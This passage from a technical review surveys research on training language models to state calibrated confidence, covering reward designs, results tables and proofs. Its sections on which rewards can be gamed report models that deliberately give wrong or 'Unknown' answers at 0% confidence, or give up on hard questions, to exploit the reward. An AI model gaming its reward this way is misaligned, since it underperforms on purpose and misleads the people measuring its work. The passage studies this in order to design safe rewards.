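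Using people or Claude as the reader throughout training would have been too slow, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each answer a probability. Because the second model rates each answer separately, its probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and a paragraph that led it to give every answer 100% would earn the maximum reward. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty:

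$$R=\log \tilde f(y)-\lambda\,\Bigl|1-\sum_{y'}\tilde f(y')\Bigr|$$

Here *f̃*(*y*) is the probability that the simulated reader assigns to the correct answer *y*, and the sum covers all the listed answers. The paper proves that the reward is a proper scoring rule whenever λ is greater than 1, and uses λ = 5.

### Results on familiar and new subjects

The table compares the trained model with a version of Llama 2 7B trained with reinforcement learning for correctness only. Claude was the reader in every row except the second. Jeopardy has quiz questions, and BioASQ has biomedical questions written by experts. For the biographies, Claude checked each claim separately against Wikipedia.

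| Test | Accuracy, correctness training | Accuracy, both stages | ECE, correctness training | ECE, first stage only | ECE, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
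| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

Calibration improved on every test without loss of accuracy. However, the comparison with correctness training overstates the method's advantage, because the correctness-trained model states no confidence and the researchers counted each of its answers as 100% confident. Its ECE is therefore its error rate. A stronger baseline is the original Llama 2 7B with eight example summaries in its prompt, which had an ECE of 0.257 on TriviaQA. Summary distillation lowered this to 0.166 and reinforcement learning to 0.108. GPT-4 with the same kind of prompt had an ECE of 0.119 but was far more accurate.

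The improvement carried over fully to Jeopardy, whose questions resemble TriviaQA's, but only partly to science and medicine. On BioASQ, accuracy was 38.9% and ECE was 0.342. If all the error was overconfidence, average confidence would be about 73%. Band and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy on biographies to the trained models writing more claims that are vague but correct.

Band and colleagues don't report AUROC or Brier scores, but their charts show that the trained model uses a wide range of confidence levels and that its accuracy rises with its confidence. Its low ECE therefore doesn't come from giving every answer the same confidence level. They tested no Llama model larger than 7 billion parameters.

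### Words of doubt mean different things to different readers

Both methods train a model for one particular reader, so the gains depend on how closely real readers resemble that reader. Mistral-7B trained with LACIE reached an AUROC of 0.74 when the listener in training was also Mistral-7B, and 0.65 when it was Llama3-8B.

People also disagree about what expressions of doubt mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If a model used the word only for claims with a 42% chance of being true, it would be calibrated for the average reader but would mislead readers at either end of that range. The meaning also changes with the subject. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when a doctor is talking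 about deafness than about insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. Speakers sometimes hedge just to be polite, so a listener may discount a hedge that the speaker meant literally.

Models may also use a phrase for answers that are right much less often than people would expect. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then asked models to answer questions using these phrases, and found the value for each phrase that best predicted whether answers using it were right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on SciQ.

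| Phrase | Probability people attach to it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's answers were apparently right more often when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely". The right-hand column describes how often the answers were correct, not how GPT-4o would define the phrases. Some of the values probably rest on very few answers, since it is hard to believe that every answer GPT-4o called "likely" was wrong. But the problem goes beyond a few phrases, since translating GPT-4o's phrases with the human values gave an AUROC of 0.41 on GSM8K, which is worse than chance. The fitted values raised it to about 0.6.

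The fitted values can be used as a correction without training the model. Using them with Qwen2.5-72B, Duan and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.717 on SciQ, compared with 0.568 for the probability of the model's own answer. But this helps only if software translates the phrases into numbers. A person who reads "very likely" in the original text will still assume a probability of about 85%.

These disagreements matter because people act on stated confidence, as Kapoor and colleagues found in a user study. They affect LACIE more than linguistic calibration, because LACIE teaches a model to signal confidence through tone and detail. After linguistic calibration, Llama 2 7B writes paragraphs with many percentages, which leave less room for interpretation. Even so, Band and colleagues' test with human readers probably understates the problem, because they selected annotators who gave the expected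 readings in two qualifying rounds and later removed five whose judgments no longer agreed well with Claude's. The remaining annotators' readings of the trained model's confidence still had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's.

### A number after each sentence

Numbers avoid most of this ambiguity, and a model can attach one to each sentence of a long answer. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model with access to evidence rates each sentence's accuracy on the same scale. One version uses GRPO, with a logarithmic reward for confidence numbers that match these ratings. The other uses DPO on pairs of answers that differ only in their confidence numbers. The preferred answer has the fact-checker's ratings, and the other has random wrong numbers.

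The sentences in each DPO pair are the same, so the model learns only which numbers to write. GRPO can also change the sentences, because its reward covers the whole answer. A model could then get a higher reward by writing only safe, obvious statements, so Zhang and colleagues also reward informative answers.

On three sets of questions that call for long answers, the trained models were better calibrated than methods that compare many sampled answers, and about 20 times faster. The training also helped on new subjects and on short questions. To compare models on identical text, the researchers had them rate the sentences of a fixed answer one at a time, and training improved calibration on this task too. Software can easily use the numbers, for example to hide or highlight every sentence rated below 5.

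## Reinforcement learning that scores the stated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward only on whether the answer is correct. Several groups have made it depend on the model's stated confidence as well. The model answers a question and states its confidence, and an automatic check grades the answer. Higher confidence increases the reward for a correct answer and reduces it for a wrong one. As with ConfTuner, training requires only the grade, not a target confidence.

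Because the model produces both the answer and the confidence, it can make its confidence accurate without learning what it knows, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%.

### Training only the number

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating the model's answer as fixed text and training only how the model writes the confidence number after it. The reward is the logarithmic score, which is proper. For a stated confidence *q*, it equals log *q* if the answer is right and log(1 − *q*) if it is wrong.

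The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, the researchers clip the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999. A wrong answer still scores −6.9 with a confidence of 10, compared with −2.3 with a 9, so 10 gives a better expected score than 9 only if the answer has more than about a 97.8% chance of being right.

They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA with PPO and LoRA, which took seven days on one graphics card.

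| Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for a number | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Similarity of ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Classifier reading the frozen model | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

The trained model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than ten samples did, with almost no extra computation per question. PPO-M and PPO-C, which correct a general reward model without checking facts, did no better than prompting in the same comparison, with ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361. On four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the classifier always had a lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt, but Rewarding Doubt had a higher AUROC on three of them.

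On unfamiliar questions, Rewarding Doubt did better than the classifier. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it cut the prompted model's ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 and raised AUROC from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE stayed at about 0.29. The model answered 71.6% of those questions correctly, so stating 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of 0.284. Some of the remaining error must therefore be underconfidence, perhaps because the model learned to state its confidence on trivia questions without answer options.

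Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not compare their method with RLVR, since it isn't meant to improve the answers.

### Rewarding the answer and the number together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train both at once. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), takes the usual reward for correctness and subtracts the Brier penalty. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

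$$R = y-(q-y)^2.$$

At a stated confidence of 70%, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting *p*. Its expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*. If it has two candidate answers, with 60% and 30% chances of being right, the first has an expected reward of 0.36 and the second 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

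The Brier penalty alone lacks the second incentive. If a model states its true probability of being correct, *p*, its expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.24 at *p* = 0.6. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets 0, the same reward as a correct answer with a stated confidence of 100%, and is much easier to produce.

Damani and colleagues confirmed this by further training an RLVR-trained model with the Brier penalty alone. The model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero, but its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect zero. When they applied the same penalty only to the text after the answer, much as in Rewarding Doubt, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than if the model had stated 62% confidence every time.

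### How RLCR compares with ordinary training

The main experiment started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Answering a question normally requires two of the paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these two from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They prompted the model to reason, answer, analyze its own uncertainty and then state a confidence from 0 to 1. They trained it using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec found to cause overconfidence.

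The last two columns of the table show averages over six question sets unlike the training data. These sets cover trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
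| RLVR plus a trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The comparison with RLVR alone is a weak test, because that model was never trained to state a confidence. The researchers obtained one by adding a sentence that asked for it after the answer. The resulting ECE of 0.37 equals the error rate, as one would expect from a model that states nearly 100% confidence in every answer. The classifier, a second Qwen2.5-7B trained to grade the first one's answers, is a fairer comparison. RLCR uses one model instead of two, and it did slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA and more clearly better in AUROC on the other questions (0.68 against 0.58).

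On the other questions, RLVR made calibration worse than in the base model and RLCR made it better, but RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still large. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and stating 62% confidence every time would score about 0.235, so most of the improvement over RLVR came from getting the average confidence right.

RLCR did less well on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection, it matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier also reached an ECE of 0.10, but it ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR caught up with the classifier when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. However, that version's accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, because it often reached the right answer in its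 reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, close to plain RLCR's 50.9%.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses became less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

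Results on other models were weaker. On OLMo-2-7B, ECE fell from 0.38 with RLVR to 0.09 with RLCR, but AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. On Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.236 from always stating the model's average accuracy as its confidence. The same model improved more on unfamiliar questions, where RLCR lowered ECE from 0.29 to 0.17 and raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.71. The results here for RLCR and Rewarding Doubt only cover models with up to 9 billion parameters, so their effect on a model the size of LLaMA-2-70B is unknown.

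### Which rewards a model can game

RLCR is one of many rewards that combine correctness with confidence, and some of the others pay a model to fail on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which ones are safe. They describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence *c*: *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. They call a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

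1. Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
2. The best confidence to state is the true probability of being right.
3. The expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

The third condition rules out deliberate failure. Without it, a model could get more reward by lowering its own chance of success and reporting that lower chance accurately. A weaker version of the definition allows rewards to stay constant where the original requires them to rise or fall, so plain RLVR satisfies it.

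Their main theorem turns the weaker version into something one can check directly. A reward passes exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{1-c}=-\frac{g'(c)}{c}\;\ge 0 \quad\text{for every } c,\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0).$$

The first part fixes the ratio between how much a small increase in *c* lowers the reward for a wrong answer and how much it raises the reward for a right one. At 80% confidence, the reduction must be four times the increase. If an answer has exactly an 80% chance of being right, the expected gain and loss cancel, so the model has no reason to change its stated confidence. The second part requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is zero. Checking this at zero is enough because the expected reward for honestly stated confidence rises at a rate of *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*), and this gap can't shrink as *c* grows.

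Suppose the reward is correctness minus *k* times the Brier penalty. At zero confidence a right answer earns 1 − *k* and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if *k* is at most 1. RLCR, with *k* = 1, is right at the limit. At *k* = 2, an honest model expects

$$p-2p(1-p),$$

which for *p* = 0.2 is 0.2 − 0.32, or −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets 0 and is therefore the better choice. The same holds for every question on which the model has less than a 50% chance.

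No weight makes the logarithmic score a safe replacement for the Brier penalty across the whole range of confidence, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. At full weight, the model gets more reward on average by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Rewarding Doubt can safely use the logarithmic score on its own only because its training can't change the answer.

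### Models that gave up on hard questions

Evidence that models find such loopholes was mixed at first. Damani and colleagues built a guessing game in which the model sees up to five draws from five options and predicts the next one. When trained with the logarithmic score, Qwen2.5-7B soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, though, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, not far below RLCR's 62.1%. Every question in that test included both paragraphs needed to answer it, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when they were absent.

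Tan and colleagues split their results by difficulty to look for this kind of selective failure. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards. The first two columns are for HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, and DeepMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
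| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this, since failing deliberately increases the reward only on questions the model would probably get wrong. Models that gamed the reward typically answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and on DeepMath the model stopped attempting the problems altogether.

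On Big-Math, the same reward did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. A model therefore won't always learn to exploit a loophole in the reward, and the researchers do not establish what determines whether it does. Selective gaming is also easy to overlook, because overall accuracy can still rise during training if a model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones.

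With a small enough weight on the logarithmic score, about 0.19, the reward was safe for confidences above 0.5%, the lowest value the model could state. Accuracy stayed close to that of training for correctness only.

### Grading at every threshold

RLCR is a version of the threshold grading that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*).

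Suppose a model states a confidence *c*, and software submits its answer whenever *c* is at least the threshold and declines otherwise. The answer then counts at every threshold up to *c*. Adding up the scores over all thresholds, with a weight *w*(*t*) on each, gives

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

With *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), these equal 1 − (1 − *c*)² and −*c*², which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every weighting of this kind gives a safe reward if the first integral is finite. Conversely, every safe reward is such a weighted sum plus fixed bonuses, with at least as large a bonus for a right answer as for a wrong one.

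The reward penalizes overconfidence more if high thresholds get more weight, and underconfidence more if low thresholds do. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, RLCR lowers the expected reward by 0.04 whether the model states 80% or 40% instead. Equal weight on all thresholds gives a reward of *c* for a right answer and *c* + log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, which lowers the expected reward by 0.077 for stating 80% but only 0.038 for 40%. One of the rewards designed to penalize underconfidence more lowers it by 0.020 for 80% and 0.028 for 40%. Stating 60% still gives the highest expected reward under all three, so the choice of weights matters when training falls short of the optimum, as it usually does.

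Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B with eight safe rewards that differed in how much they tolerated overconfidence. Training only for correctness produced the most overconfident models. As intended, average overconfidence tended to fall as the rewards became less tolerant of it. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath was an exception, which they attributed to badly formatted answers.

A safe reward can still weaken training. With equal weight on all thresholds, Qwen2.5-3B solved 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% when rewarded only for correctness. This is possibly because the equal-weight reward gives very little for trying hard problems. A model that has a 20% chance of success and reports it honestly earns about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.04 under RLCR and 0.20 under RLVR. RLCR has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Going from a 10% to a 20% chance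 of success raises its expected reward by 0.03, compared with 0.10 for RLVR.

### Telling the model the threshold

The most literal way to use threshold grading is to put the threshold in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B, drawing a random threshold for each math training problem. This failed, as the threshold in the prompt hardly changed how often the model declined to answer. The model declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 100%. The researchers attribute the failure to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The penalty for a wrong answer also varies greatly, from 1 point at a threshold of 50% to 99 points at 99%.

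They then had the model state a confidence *q* instead, which software compared with the threshold *t* afterwards. To keep the rewards bounded, they rescaled each test so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and declining earns 2*t* − 1. Averaging the reward equally over all thresholds gives 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward derived in a different way. A user can choose any threshold without retraining the model.

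The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Smoothed ECE is a version of ECE that does not depend on bin edges.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.599 |
| Trained for correctness only (PPO) | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.518 |
| Trained on stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.161 |
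| PPO's reward predictor | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.208 |

The trained model's confidence was lower, and it was also informative. Its Brier score was 0.161, well below the 0.239 it would have scored by always stating 39.5%. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems, but its stated confidence scored only slightly better than the 0.218 it would have got by always stating 68%.

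The method in the fourth row needs no special reward. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward of each response. When the reward is for correctness, that prediction is an estimate of the probability that the response is correct. Reading this estimate at the end of the response gave the best calibration in the table. GRPO doesn't use a critic, but developers who already train with PPO have one, though many delete it after training.

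The critic did worse on unfamiliar questions. Wu and colleagues trained the models on mathematics alone, then tested them on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The critic's smoothed ECE was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for the model trained to state its confidence and 0.821 for the original. Even 0.459 is a poor result, although Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. The model got 5.8% of the questions right, so its average confidence must have been around 50%. AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, which fits the experiments by Kapoor and colleagues and by Kadavath and colleagues, where ranking transferred better than calibration.

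The same training can also attach a confidence to each step of a solution. No one had graded the steps, so Wu and colleagues combined the step confidences into one number and rewarded it according to whether the final answer was correct. Multiplying the confidences can inflate them, because ten steps at 80% each give a product of only 11%. Using the lowest step confidence pushes the model to find the weakest step. Measured against GPT-5's judgments of individual steps, AUROC rose from 0.617 before training to 0.741 with the product and 0.788 with the minimum. The confidences were still poorly calibrated, with a smoothed ECE of 0.258 at best.

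### Several answers with probabilities

When a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should not add up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added the confidences of the distinct answers. The RLCR model's totals stayed near 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions they exceeded 100%, but by less than the RLVR model's totals did.

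A model can keep its confidences consistent more easily if it writes the alternatives side by side. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to do this. The model reasons once and then lists *K* different answers, each with a probability. For a patient with fever who is coughing up blood, it might list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. With *y*ᵢ equal to 1 if answer *i* is right, the reward is

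$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}y_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-y_i)^2.$$

Each answer counts fully for correctness, but its Brier penalty is divided by *K*, the number of answers. For three answers, this corresponds to *k* = 1/3, well within the safe range. If only one answer can be right, a separate rule keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

They trained Qwen3-8B this way and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model that responded three times.

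| Task | Right answers per set, three responses | Right answers per set, one list | First answer right, three responses | First answer right, one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% |
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% |
| Short programming tasks | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% |

One list contained more right answers than three separate responses on every task, and it needed less than half as much text. In diagnosis, however, the first answer on the list was right 12 percentage points less often than the single-answer model's. That model would be better for someone who will act on only one diagnosis, while a doctor deciding which tests to order might prefer the list.

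## Why trained confidence stays on a few values, and two remedies

A reward like RLCR's is highest when a model states its true chance of being right, so training on it should produce low confidence on hard questions and high confidence on easy ones. In practice, trained models keep stating the same few values, most of them high. Two papers from September 2026 offer different explanations and remedies.

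Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, first tested models that had no confidence training. They sampled ten responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on about 37,000 math problems. The models gave the same few high confidence values to right and wrong answers. All three gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, although Qwen3-8B got about 39% of similar problems wrong.

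Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its average ECE on eight math test sets from 0.344 to 0.145, but the three most common confidence values still covered 68% of its answers. The trained model solved 91% of the competition problems in MATH-500 and 52% of the university-level problems in MinervaMath. Its accuracy was therefore 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

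During training, AUROC fell as ECE improved, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model was only correcting its average confidence. But on their eight test sets, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824, so the model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree. The training figures may look worse because training kept only problems that the model solved only some of the time, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

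### Why rarely stated numbers stay rare

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Suppose the model writes number *i* with probability π*ᵢ* and earns an average reward of *uᵢ* when it does. Its average reward over all numbers is *J*. The model's raw score for number *i*, its logit η*ᵢ*, then moves in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

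If π*ᵢ* is tiny, the logit barely moves, however good the number would be.

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time, but writes a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its rollouts and 0.50 in the other 1%. Writing 0.50 is better, with an average Brier penalty of 0.25 compared with 0.4525 for 0.95. But the gradient that would make 0.50 more likely is only about 0.002. If the model wrote each number half the time, the gradient would be about 25 times larger, at 0.051. Wang and colleagues prove a general limit: when one number has probability 1 − ε, the gradients for all the numbers add up to at most 2ε times the difference between the best and worst average rewards. In this example, the limit is 2 × 0.01 × 0.2025, or about 0.004.

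GRPO typically compares eight rollouts of the same question. In this example, all eight would have a confidence of 0.95 in about 92% of groups, so GRPO would have no differences in confidence to compare.

This slows learning but doesn't stop it, because real models start with several common numbers rather than one, and training on one question also changes the model's behavior on others. RLCR did lower ECE. The argument mainly explains why the model lowers it by moving probability among a few familiar numbers instead of using the whole scale.

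### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Changing the reward has not solved the problem. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) study a different weakness of RLCR, which trains the whole response with one reward. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by writing fewer high-confidence responses, but these are also more likely to be right, so accuracy falls. Ma and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the gradient that improves calibration points partly against the one that improves accuracy.

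Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), therefore gives each response two rewards. The reasoning and answer receive the usual reward for correctness. The reward for the confidence *c* is −|*c* − *t*|, where the target *t* is a mixture of the answer's own grade and the share of right answers in its group. Each reward changes only its own tokens. On five math test sets, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 with DCPO, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 with RLCR. Removing the separation lowered DCPO's accuracy to 57.3% and raised its ECE to 0.258.

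The paper's proof that DCPO leads to accurate confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, but the confidence reward isn't one because it uses an absolute difference. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time and the two parts of the target have equal weight. Right answers then have a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, a squared penalty would lead it to state a confidence of 0.6, but the absolute penalty leads it to state 0.8.

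When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, the model gave the same confidence value for 59% of its answers on the math tests. This result doesn't support Ma and colleagues' earlier report that DCPO spreads confidence evenly over the scale.

CoCA, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Confidence Before Answering*, also uses separate rewards, but the model states its confidence before it starts the problem. A Brier penalty compares that confidence with the share of the group's answers that were right. Training on mathematics alone cut Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on math questions from 0.54 to 0.09. On factual questions, which it had not been trained on, ECE dropped to 0.14 from an original 0.66. The confidence is available after about ten tokens, so software can send a hard question to a stronger model without waiting for an answer. However, the confidence describes the question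 and can't reflect whether a particular attempt went well.

### CalibSFT: spreading the numbers before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the model that reinforcement learning starts from. They add a stage of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, with four steps:

1. The model answers each training problem 50 times, and an automatic check grades the answers.
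2. The researchers replace the confidence in each response with a target. It is halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the grade of that answer, 1 or 0.
3. They draw the same number of responses for every target value.
4. They fine-tune the model to write the target confidence on all these responses, but to imitate the reasoning and answer only where the answer was right.

If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30. The targets still average 0.60 over all 50 attempts, which is the true success rate. Using the success rate alone would give every answer to a problem the same target, and using the grade alone would limit targets to 0 and 1. Both alternatives did worse in tests.

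The third step matters because the model solves many problems either every time or never, which made 61% of the original targets exactly 0 or 1. The balanced set has 349 responses for each of 100 targets. This spreads the numbers out, but it also makes the average target 0.5, whatever the model's real accuracy. The effect shows on GSM8K, which is easy for Qwen3-8B. After CalibSFT alone, the model got 94.6% of the problems right, but its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306, nearly all of it from underconfidence. Reinforcement learning with RLCR then lowered the ECE to 0.028.

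The fourth step is there because Hager and colleagues found that training on wrong answers made a model less accurate. Here, a model trained to imitate the wrong reasoning as well had the same accuracy on the math tests as CalibSFT, 58.5%, but a higher ECE, 0.169 compared with 0.142.

The table shows five reinforcement-learning methods, each starting from Qwen3-8B, either plain or with the CalibSFT stage added. All the training data were mathematics. The general questions come from eight sets covering trivia, reading comprehension and logic. Rewarding Doubt was applied after ordinary training for correctness. C3RL uses whole numbers from 0 to 9.

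| Method | ECE, math | ECE, math, with CalibSFT | AUROC, math | AUROC, math, with CalibSFT | ECE, general | ECE, general, with CalibSFT | AUROC, general | AUROC, general, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.811 | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.699 | 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.807 | 0.856 | 0.241 | 0.189 | 0.668 | 0.712 |
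| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.782 | 0.851 | 0.324 | 0.173 | 0.681 | 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.684 | 0.797 | 0.480 | 0.174 | 0.622 | 0.630 |

CalibSFT improved every average in the table and raised accuracy by a little over one point on average. The confidence values also spread out. With RLCR, the three most common values covered 21% of the math answers, down from 68%. On Gemma 4 E2B, RLCR with CalibSFT reduced ECE over six test sets from 0.234 to 0.125.

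Confidence estimates still have sizeable errors on general questions, mostly on obscure facts. The model trained using RLCR with CalibSFT correctly answered 24% of the questions in NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Its ECE there was 0.309, so its average confidence was probably around 55%. Its average Brier score on the general questions was 0.232, where lower is better. Using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have scored 0.248, while using its accuracy on each question set would have scored 0.206, better than the model's own estimates.

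Better ranking is still useful because it lets the model answer more questions within a given error limit. Wang and colleagues looked for confidence cutoffs that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit, with at least 95% certainty. With a 10% limit on math, the model could answer 31% of the questions after RLCR alone and 63% after CalibSFT and RLCR. With a 20% limit on general questions, no cutoff met the limit after RLCR alone, but the model trained with both could answer 20% of the questions. A perfect ranking would have allowed about 55%.

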